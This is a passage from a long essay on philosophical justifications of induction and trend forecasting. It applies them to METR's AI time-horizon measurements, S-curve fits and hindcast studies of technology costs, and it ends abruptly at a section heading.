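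To prove this, for each method let R be the total number of points by which she trails it, or 0 if she doesn't. In the next round she falls behind that method by a further r points, where r is negative if she gains on it. The error of a weighted average is never greater than the weighted average of the errors, and her weights are proportional to the Rs, so the products R × r add up to zero or less across all methods.

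Now (R + r)² = R² + 2Rr + r². The 2Rr terms add up to zero or less, and each r² is at most 1, so the sum of the squared Rs grows by at most m in a round. After n rounds the sum is at most mn, so no single R can exceed √(mn), an average of √(m/n) per round.

With three methods, the bound is about 0.55 after 10 rounds and 0.055 after 1,000. A bound of 0.55 is worthless, because even if one method has been perfect, the meta-inductivist is sure of a success rate of only 0.45, whereas someone who predicts 0.5 every time is sure of at least 0.5. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 300 rounds, or 300 years of annual forecasts. These are worst cases, and the actual gap can be much smaller. In the aircraft example, the gap after five rounds is 0.22, while the bound is 0.77.

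Schurz also has a version in which weights grow exponentially with past success, and its bound is 1.77√((ln m)/n). This bound is slightly worse for three methods, at 0.59 after ten rounds, but much better for large pools. With 100 methods and 1,000 rounds it is 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the simpler version.

We can guarantee considerably more from ten rounds if the methods give probabilities for yes-or-no events and we score them differently. Sterkenburg describes a Bayesian version, in which the forecaster multiplies each method's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. If she starts with equal weights on three methods, her combined forecasts give the actual course of events at least a third of the probability that the best method gave it, however long the series.

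Suppose the best method gives a probability of 90% to what happens in each of ten years. It then gives the ten-year history a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The combination gives that history at least 0.12, which is equivalent to about 81% a year. So the first bound understates how useful a short record can be. But much of the loss can come at the start. If the other two methods give only 10% to what happens in the first year, her forecast gives it 37%.

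### What the guarantee leaves out

All these bounds concern totals or averages over the rounds already played. The next forecast can be completely wrong, as it was for the aircraft in year 9, and every method in the pool may be bad.

The theorem also compares the meta-inductivist only with individual methods that she could have followed from start to finish. Suppose she scores the methods for 40 years in which the aircraft's range doubles every year and then stops growing. The plateau method has been wrong by 50 points in each of the 40 years, so she predicts a doubling for another 21 years before she gives that method any weight. Her success rate is still close to the best in the pool, because no method in it did well both before and after growth stopped.

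A method that predicts the previous year's growth will repeat would have been wrong only once. The forecaster would have done much better with this method in her pool, but someone has to think of including it. Machine learning researchers also study rules with guarantees that go beyond a comparison with the best fixed method, and these rules are better suited to a changing technology.

Meta-induction is also less useful to people who can't act on a weighted average of forecasts. A company that gets a forecast of 46% growth can perhaps build a smaller factory, but a parliament either passes a law or doesn't. Sterkenburg discusses two ways to adapt meta-induction to yes-or-no predictions. The forecaster can choose at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, but the guarantee then covers only her expected success, and it fails if events depend on her choice. Schurz prefers a group of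 meta-inductivists who divide their answers in roughly the right proportions. The group's average success is then nearly optimal, but this doesn't much help a parliament that has to make a single decision.

### Method-induction

Briesen proposes a repair that stays closer to Reichenbach. He applies the straight rule to the success rates of forecasting methods, and calls this method-induction. Its user tries only to find out which methods are reliable, not to predict events. A method is reliable if the limiting frequency of its correct predictions is above some threshold, say 0.8.

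The argument has the same form as Reichenbach's. If there is a reliable method, the frequency of its correct predictions has a limit above 0.8, and the straight rule's estimates will approach that limit in the long run. If there is no reliable method, no procedure can find one. Method-induction is therefore at least as good as any other way of looking for reliable methods.

The soothsayer is no longer a counterexample, because even though he can predict events that have no limiting frequency, nobody can find a reliable method where none exists. Briesen adds that when we apply method-induction to the methods people actually use, we find that scientific methods have done better than clairvoyance, which gives us a reason to rely on them.

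Method-induction has some advantages over Schurz's approach. It doesn't require coding predictions as numbers between 0 and 1. It also covers methods that produce general laws, since we can count how many of those laws turn out to be false. Briesen also thinks it is more likely to persuade people who distrust science, because they can follow it without knowing any learning theory.

Choosing methods by their track record brings back two of Reichenbach's problems, as Briesen admits. It guarantees nothing at any finite time, and rival convergent rules have the same long-run guarantee but may select different methods now. A method that has been right 40 times out of 40 also has to fail ten times in a row before its success rate falls to 0.8. When several reliable methods disagree, the user needs a further rule for choosing among them. Briesen suggests staying with the best one until another leads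 it by a set margin.

Meta-induction seems the better repair for someone who has to forecast from a short series. It produces an actual forecast every year, and its guarantee, though weak, is quantified. Method-induction is more useful for the question Briesen cares about most, whether to trust science or its rivals, because both have long records.

### From the record to the method

Meta-induction differs from ordinary induction, which Schurz also wanted to justify, so he too needs an empirical step. He argues that inductive methods have so far been more successful than non-inductive ones, so a meta-inductivist will favour them. This isn't circular, because the justification for meta-induction is mathematical. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, remarks that Schurz gives this step less than two pages of a 372-page book.

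Sterkenburg objects that a meta-inductivist can favour a method without following it. If science has 30% of the weight and 70 other methods have 1% each, the others together outweigh science whenever they agree. Favouring science amounts to following it only if science has been so far ahead that the weighted forecast is nearly the same as its own. Even then, the meta-inductivist has a reason to follow science for the next prediction only, since its lead may disappear later.

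Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, denies even that. Predicting by coin toss isn't justified just because the toss happens to agree with careful scientific reasoning. One method is justified by its agreement with another only if there is a good reason for the agreement. Henderson finds no such reason here, since ordinary induction, if it succeeds, does so because of how the world is structured, not because it resembles meta-induction.

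I think Henderson is right, but the objection matters more to someone answering Hume than to someone choosing a forecast. The aircraft forecaster can use the weighted average itself, without a separate justification for extending the curve. By the same argument, though, people who extend curves can't claim Schurz's theorem as support for their method. The theorem supports giving weight to the exponential forecast only as long as the record favours that forecast.

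Briesen mentions a related complaint, that meta-induction justifies predictions of particular events but not general laws. No one can score the prediction "The range will always double" in a single round. A forecaster could make five-year forecasts instead of annual ones, but ten rounds would then take 50 years if the forecasts don't overlap.

### Growing pools and identical records

The theorem assumes a finite pool of methods. In *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?* (2010), Eckhart Arnold proved that meta-induction no longer works when the pool is infinite. For example, if the pool has one method for every possible sequence of yes and no answers, some method always has a perfect record. But after any number of rounds, the methods that are still perfect split evenly between yes and no on the next event, so their records don't help predict it.

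The pool of forecasting methods is always finite, but it grows as people invent new ones. Sterkenburg argued in 2019 that Schurz needs a guarantee that can cope with this growth. Schurz replied in *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2021) by extending the theorem to pools that grow without limit, as long as the number of methods, m, grows more slowly than any exponential function of n. The bound 1.77√(ln m/n) then goes to zero. It would not shrink if the pool covered every yes-or-no sequence of length n, because that takes 2ⁿ methods, which keeps ln m/n at ln 2.

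This answer is satisfactory for forecasters because their pools of methods don't keep doubling every year. But they still have to decide how to treat a new method that has no score for the earlier rounds.

Bakshi raises a harder problem, which arises even in a small pool. For any method with a good record, other methods have made exactly the same predictions so far but will make different ones later. Suppose the aircraft forecaster's pool contains the exponential method and nine variants that have also predicted doubling so far but predict no growth next year. The ten records are identical, so she gives the methods equal weights and predicts 10% growth, instead of the 100% she would have predicted without the variants.

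Schurz would leave such variants out because they are more complex. Bakshi replies that this assumes they can't be right, an inductive assumption of the kind Schurz wanted to avoid. The theorem still holds, since the variants will lose their weight if the range doubles again, but the problem is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know when a trend will break. If one person expects AI progress to continue until 2040 and another expects it to stop in 2028, and both have predicted continued progress every year so far, we can't use their records to choose between them.

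### Carrying a record into a new domain

Suppose a panel of experts has forecast the progress of aircraft well for 30 years, and an investor wants to rely on it to forecast AI. She assumes that whatever made the panel successful with aircraft will also work for AI. This is the uniformity assumption again, applied to methods instead of events, and someone who considers AI radically new will reject it.

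Schurz's theorem doesn't settle the dispute. The investor could treat the AI forecasts as further rounds of the aircraft game, and the theorem would hold for the combined series. But the change of subject from aircraft to AI could then have the same effect as the end of the 40 years of doubling. She might follow the panel through many years of failed AI forecasts and still be nearly optimal by the theorem's standard.

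If she starts a new record with the first AI forecasts, she doesn't have to assume anything about other domains, and the theorem applies from the first round whatever the domain is like. But if she has made annual forecasts with three methods since 2019, she has about seven rounds, for which the simple bound is 0.65. She also can't infer from the new record that the leading method will stay ahead, since that would be another induction, but she can use the weights without inferring it.

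In the Bayesian version, a useful middle course is for the investor to choose unequal starting weights. Sterkenburg explains that the investor's combined forecasts are then guaranteed to give the actual course of events at least w times the probability that the best method gave it, where w is that method's starting weight.

Suppose that, because of how other technologies developed, she gives a starting weight of 0.8 to the exponential method and 0.1 each to the plateau and no-change methods. Her guarantee improves from a third to four fifths if the exponential method turns out best, but falls to a tenth if the plateau method does. Sterkenburg prefers equal weights because they give the strongest guarantee that holds whichever method is best.

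The investor can therefore decide how much worse a guarantee she would accept if AI doesn't resemble earlier technologies, without having to decide whether it does. She can also correct a wrong choice quickly when the evidence is clear. For example, if the plateau method gives a probability of 90% to what happens in each of the next two years, and the other two methods each give it 10%, the plateau method's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

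Some good predictions in a new domain don't rest on any method's track record. Bakshi gives the example of Marie Curie, who inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. The philosopher John Norton, who thinks that facts about a domain determine whether an induction in it is good, counts Curie's inference as good because of what was already known about crystals. A meta-inductivist at the time would have had no track record that favoured it. They could have added it to their pool, but it would have affected their first forecast only if they gave it a substantial starting weight, and they would have needed some knowledge of crystals to see why it deserved one.

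People also have to agree on the record. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, points out that the parties to real debates about induction, especially early modern ones, often disagreed about what had happened. Technology forecasters have a milder form of this problem. If the aircraft reaches 320 kilometres only with a strong tailwind, one person will score year 6 as a doubling and another won't. They will then give the same three methods different weights, even though the theorem holds for both.

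## Whether AI progress offers a stable series to project

Every method considered so far, from the straight rule to meta-induction, needs a record of measurements. For AI, forecasters most often extend the record of time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated time horizons for models going back to 2019 and found that they grow roughly exponentially.

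The time horizon is a growing quantity, while Reichenbach's straight rule is about frequencies. So we need a version of the rule for growth.

### From frequencies to growth rates

Take a quantity with yearly values x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. Its growth in a year is the change in its natural logarithm. The rule's user averages the changes so far and posits that the long-run growth rate is

r = [(ln x₁ − ln x₀) + (ln x₂ − ln x₁) + … + (ln xₙ − ln xₙ₋₁)]/n = (ln xₙ − ln x₀)/n.

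The doubling time is then (ln 2)/r. The electric aircraft's range grew from 10 to 160 kilometres in four years, so r is (ln 16)/4, or ln 2, which is one doubling a year. Reichenbach's convergence proof applies unchanged, because the estimate at each stage is again the average whose limit we want.

Average compound growth depends only on the first and last values in a series. An aircraft with ranges of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 160 kilometres in successive years has the same average growth as one that doubled its range every year, even though its progress was uneven.

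Most forecasters instead fit a straight line to the logarithms by least squares, which uses every measurement. For the aircraft that made one big jump, the line rises by 0.82 doublings a year, which is 77% annual growth instead of 100%. The line is also less sensitive than the average to an error at either end. With 15 evenly spaced measurements, an error in the last one changes the average nearly three times as much as it changes the line's slope.

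If the average growth rate has a limit, the slope of the line fitted to the whole record approaches the same limit. Fitting the line is therefore one of the rival convergent rules, and Reichenbach's proof gives no reason to choose between it and the average. A statistician would usually choose the line, but she would do so because of her beliefs about measurement error.

More basically, the limit may not be worth knowing. Anything with a ceiling has a long-run growth rate of zero, because a finite amount of growth averaged over more and more years approaches zero. As with the frequency of doublings, the estimate of someone using the rule gets close to zero only long after growth has ended. If the aircraft's range stays at 160 kilometres for four years, she still estimates its growth at 41% a year. Someone who is sure there is a ceiling knows the limit before measuring anything but still can't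 say how far the aircraft will fly next year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs each AI model about six times on every task and fits the curve

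p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. METR chooses h and β to match the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, METR found that the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

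The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work by itself. It also does not mean that a model has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

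Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h for the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line. In March 2025 the line showed h doubling about every seven months since 2019, and the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 alone was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. METR also tried linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which speeds up towards infinity at a fixed date, and both fitted much worse.

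This is a lot of regularity for a field that people call radically new. The trend runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to models trained to reason step by step, which only appeared in late 2024. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different levels.

### One record and several forecasts

In January 2026 METR published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days for the period since 2023 (interval 107 to 161).

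The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in late November 2025. There are about 402 days from then to the end of 2026, so the two doubling times give these forecasts:

| Record used | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 21 hours | 17 to 28 hours |
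| Since 2023 | 131 days | 42 hours | 28 to 68 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of two after 13 months and by a factor of nearly four after 25 months. We can't use the straight rule to choose between them, because leaving out the years before 2023 doesn't change the limit, if there is one.

Other starting dates are also possible. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. Tadepalli used the rate since 2023 because it better covers the period in which people have applied leading AI systems to research. This reason is sensible, but it comes from a view about what drives progress rather than from the series. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, fits a trend to each period and calls the resulting dates an extrapolation,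 not a forecast.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast for the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40.

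In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. It came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Projecting from these two models alone would have given a doubling time of about 60 days and a horizon of over 500 hours by the end of the year.

But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the rule depends only on its endpoints, the doubling time could have been anything from about three weeks to more than two years, even if the five hours for its predecessor were exact.

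Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too low. In March, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Starting from 12 hours in early February, METR's two doubling times give only 38 and 68 hours by then, so her guess wasn't a plain trend forecast.

Part of Cotra's reasoning was that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can usefully share a month-long project but not an hour of debugging. If AI systems that can do 80 hours of work can also divide larger projects among themselves, their horizon may grow faster than exponentially. She doubted that this would fully work, because somebody still has to divide the project well.

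Growth continued, and in November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, the forecast of 42 hours from the record since 2023 was close, and the forecast of 21 from the whole record was about half the right figure. Cotra's January median was also too low, while her revised figure was well above what METR had found by November. The 42-hour forecast may have been close partly by luck, since METR had changed the tasks. Its accuracy also doesn't vindicate the straight rule over other methods, because a forecaster who used the record from 2019 followed the rule just as faithfully.

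### An S-curve through the same points

Another description of the record is that growth has already begun to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Such a curve is nearly exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then levels off. They found the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

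Ge and colleagues' curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This gap is less decisive than it looks, because they measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted its line to the horizon's logarithm.

Suppose a curve predicts a horizon of 4 minutes for a model whose actual horizon is 2 minutes, and 140 minutes for a model whose actual horizon is 160. The errors are 2 and 20 minutes, so after squaring, the stronger model's error counts 100 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is wrong by a factor of 2 for the weaker model and only 1.14 for the stronger one, so after squaring, the weaker model's error counts 27 times as much.

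A fit on the raw scale depends mostly on the last few models, which may suit someone who cares only about the newest systems. But the logarithmic scale is better for checking whether the growth rate has changed, because a constant rate appears there as a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of errors isn't fair, and that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it.

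The curve also failed on new data. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues didn't include, had already reached about five hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranked the paper first among misidentified S-curves.

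This criticism is a little harsh, because Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also proposed a more interesting model, in which the horizon is the product of two S-curves. The curve for the basic ability of language models inflects in November 2024, and the curve for the reasoning developers added later inflects in June 2026.

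They proved that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first, slows as each component levels off, and stops growing once the last one has levelled off. The long exponential could therefore come from a series of separate inventions, and it would end if the inventions stopped. With two components, their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November figures are evidence against a plateau at that date, but not against the idea that progress needs new inventions, since there may have been some.

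A bigger problem for anyone looking for a break is that the record would hardly show one coming. The growth rate of an S-curve with ceiling K is

r(1 − h/K),

where r is its initial rate. When the horizon has reached a tenth of its ceiling, growth is still 90% of what it was at the start. If the doubling time was 131 days to begin with, it has lengthened only to about 146, which is well inside METR's interval of 107 to 161. Yet the inflection is then only about 14 months away.

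METR gives nearly the same reason for not fitting an S-curve. The left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. This supports METR's choice of an exponential, but it also means that a good exponential fit is weak evidence that the growth will last.

### What an hour on the graph means

Even people who agree about the past can disagree about whether it was exponential, because they can measure the same progress in different ways. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares the time horizon, which has no upper limit, with the chance of success on tasks of a fixed length, which can't exceed 100%. We can translate one into the other with METR's curve, using a β of 0.86:

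| 50% time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 23% | 8% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 77% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 92% | 77% |
| 64 hours | 97% | 92% |

If the horizon quadruples at regular intervals, the first column grows exponentially and the other two follow S-curves. A company that needs AI only for one-hour tasks would see progress slow after the horizon passed one hour, while a company that wants to hand over whole projects would not. Both would be right, but if each used the straight rule to project its own recent gains, they would disagree about whether progress was slowing.

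Equal ratios of time are not equal steps in difficulty, even though the time horizon looks like the more natural choice because an hour is a familiar unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* when they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the results. The curve is close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

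A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. On tasks left out of the fitting, Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted success better than a curve that assumed equal steps.

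They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They also gave each model a single score for ability, much as examiners score students on a test whose questions differ in difficulty. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's graph. So the straight line may reflect a steady rise in ability that is somewhat misleadingly labelled in hours.

The regularity doesn't seem to depend on the exact relation between time and difficulty, which is reassuring for a forecaster. But to predict what a given ability will let AI do, she needs to know that relation for tasks longer than any in the set. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay the same for those tasks.

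Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to account for this and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

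The growth-rate form of the straight rule explains the difference. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, every logarithm is too large by ln 2.3, and this cancels when we subtract one from another. The error still shifts the forecast date for AI reaching a given level, by about five months if the doubling time is 131 days. An error that grows with task length would also change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out such an error, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

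The gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work may be much wider. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizon estimates on METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's.

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that its human completion times are those of newcomers rather than people who know the project. If the gap were constant, it would only delay each milestone at work by a little under two years, at 131 days per doubling. But Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. If that continues, the trend in METR's tasks is a poor guide even to the speed of progress at work. However,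 four months is a short record, and extending it would also be a trend forecast.

### When the tasks run out

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it introduced in January. It added the warning with its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

In February, the set had only 19 tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 already solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, METR has too few failures to tell where its success rate falls to one half. The horizon then depends heavily on a handful of tasks, and many of the human times for those tasks are estimates.

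METR excludes models with time horizons above 16 hours from its trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows the same rule. This keeps out bad measurements, but it also prevents any slowdown or speed-up above 16 hours from affecting the fitted line. The chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data up to April 2026, shows doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, almost the same as in January. That agreement is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems, because the models most likely to reveal a change are the ones METR can't measure well.

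METR responded by making new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented the November update and said these abilities are getting harder to measure. They included longer tasks and some that require judgement, where a program can't simply check the answer.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. It also asked the models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Developers can use automatic checks to train models on code and mathematics, but they have no such check for choosing a research direction. Progress on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to progress on the other, and nobody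 yet has a long series of measurements for tasks that require judgement.

Instead of measuring progress in hours, a forecaster could use a broader measure such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so ratios between scores mean nothing, and the forecaster has to average the yearly changes in the index rather than in its logarithm. The index doesn't depend on a single set of tasks, but a company can't tell from a score what the model can do.

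Anthropic's internal version of this index shows a trend break. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR thinks AI's contribution to research is probably the main reason progress is still this fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

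A forecaster who extended the index in October 2025 would have expected about half the progress that followed. If she then averaged the two years, her estimate would still be a quarter below the latest rate. Over roughly the same period, the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by only about a fifth, as its doubling time fell from 131 days to 110. The two series cover different models and tasks, so both may be accurate, but the forecaster has to decide which one to extend.

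Outsiders can't examine most of the reasons for METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

Irregularity has so far been the smallest problem in forecasting AI progress. The estimated doubling time of AI's time horizon on software tasks has stayed between about three and a half and seven months, depending on the period, through several changes in how developers build AI. After two years, the fastest of these rates gives a horizon about nine times as long as the slowest, but the rates would vary much more if the series had no stable growth rate at all. People disagree about AI progress mainly because they choose different starting dates, scales and tasks, and the straight rule doesn't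 specify which to use.

Losing the ability to measure progress is more damaging to Reichenbach's advice. He defended a person who posits, observes and corrects, and his proof doesn't apply to someone who can no longer observe. The 42-hour forecast was about tasks longer than any METR had in January 2026, so nobody could check it until METR built new ones.

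## How well trend forecasts of new technologies have done

The forecast that AI's time horizon would reach 42 hours by the end of 2026 came close, but one success is weak evidence for a method. Older technologies have much longer records, which researchers have used to test trend forecasts thousands of times. Other researchers have scored people's predictions about AI.

These results bear on two claims, that people expected too little progress and that trend forecasts do better than other methods. The first can be true without the second, because a trend forecast can also be too low. Testing the second requires scoring trend forecasts and their rivals on the same questions, with each forecast based only on figures that people had at the time.

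### Forecasting the past

Researchers can test a forecasting method by hindcasting. They take a historical series, hide the data after a certain year, forecast the hidden years from the earlier ones, and check the errors.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. One is a general form of Moore's law, a pure trend forecast in which the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage every year. Another is Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles.

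Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well. Nagy and colleagues found that this was because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cost falls by 20% with every doubling of production, and production doubles every two years, then cost falls by 20% every two years, and the two laws give the same forecast.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, got a similar result for 51 products, even though they gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew how much companies would produce. A real forecaster would have to predict production too.

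This counts somewhat against the case for causal understanding. Wright's law is closer to a causal model than Moore's, since people plausibly learn to make things cheaply by making them, but this knowledge hardly improved the forecasts. Lafond and colleagues point out that such knowledge would matter more to a government that wants to know what will happen if it pays for extra production. Adding more detail could also make forecasts worse. A formula combining the two laws fitted past costs well but predicted later ones so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their main comparison.

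### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock. The shocks accumulate. After a bad year, the cost doesn't tend to return to its old trend line but continues from its new level, so the forecaster starts from the latest figure and adds the drift for each year ahead.

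She estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, which is the growth-rate form of the straight rule restricted to recent years. Farmer and Lafond mostly used five changes, to test as many forecasts as possible, but longer records gave smaller errors, up to the 16 changes they used in their main comparison. Older data therefore improved forecasts for these technologies, whereas for AI's time horizon, forecasts from the record since 2023 did better than those from the whole record.

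If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the typical error in the logarithm τ years ahead is

K√(τ + τ²/m).

The τ under the square root comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift. For solar modules K is about 0.15, which gives these typical errors in the price:

| Years ahead | Using 5 yearly changes | Using 33 yearly changes |
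|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 2.3 |

The squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice as large as this formula implies, because the shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. With five changes, the typical error after ten years is therefore closer to a factor of three. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this tendency, their model closely matched how the errors grew over 20 years.

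Farmer and Lafond's method answers one complaint about the straight rule, that it gives no margin of error. They predicted that solar modules would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year after 2013, with roughly a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They could trust that 5% because the same method had worked on dozens of other technologies. In Reichenbach's terms, this use of evidence from other technologies is cross-induction, and it turned a blind posit into an appraised one.

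Some of the series contain trend breaks, and the measured errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast. Few of the series are long enough to test this slowdown, but we would expect it if some trends eventually level off.

### Milk and nuclear power

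Farmer and Lafond's data allowed 8,212 forecasts, but long series account for a disproportionate share, because the number of forecasts that a series allows grows roughly with the square of its length. The price of milk in the United States has a 79-year record, which by their formula allows 2,701 forecasts, about a third of the total. They found that giving every technology equal weight made little difference, so the result doesn't depend mainly on milk. But most of the 53 technologies they tested are chemicals, such as benzene, which few people would call radically new.

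A more serious problem is that failed technologies leave few data series. Nagy and colleagues included whatever data they could find, but they required at least ten years of data without a gap. This would exclude a technology that companies abandoned after five promising years, as well as the electric aircraft, which has only five measurements.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their full records showed no clear improvement. Nuclear and solar power were both new in the late 1950s. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. Between 1956 and 2013, the cost per watt of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, while nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive.

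Someone choosing between technologies in 1960 couldn't have known which one researchers would later leave out of their tests. She would have wanted to know how often a new technology that improves for five years goes on improving. We can't estimate that rate from the hindcasts, because Farmer and Lafond used the later years to decide which technologies to test.

AI has also improved faster than any technology in the set. The fastest series is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows almost sevenfold in a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily, so forecasts for AI may have larger errors than those in the table.

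### A slowdown that did not come, and one that did

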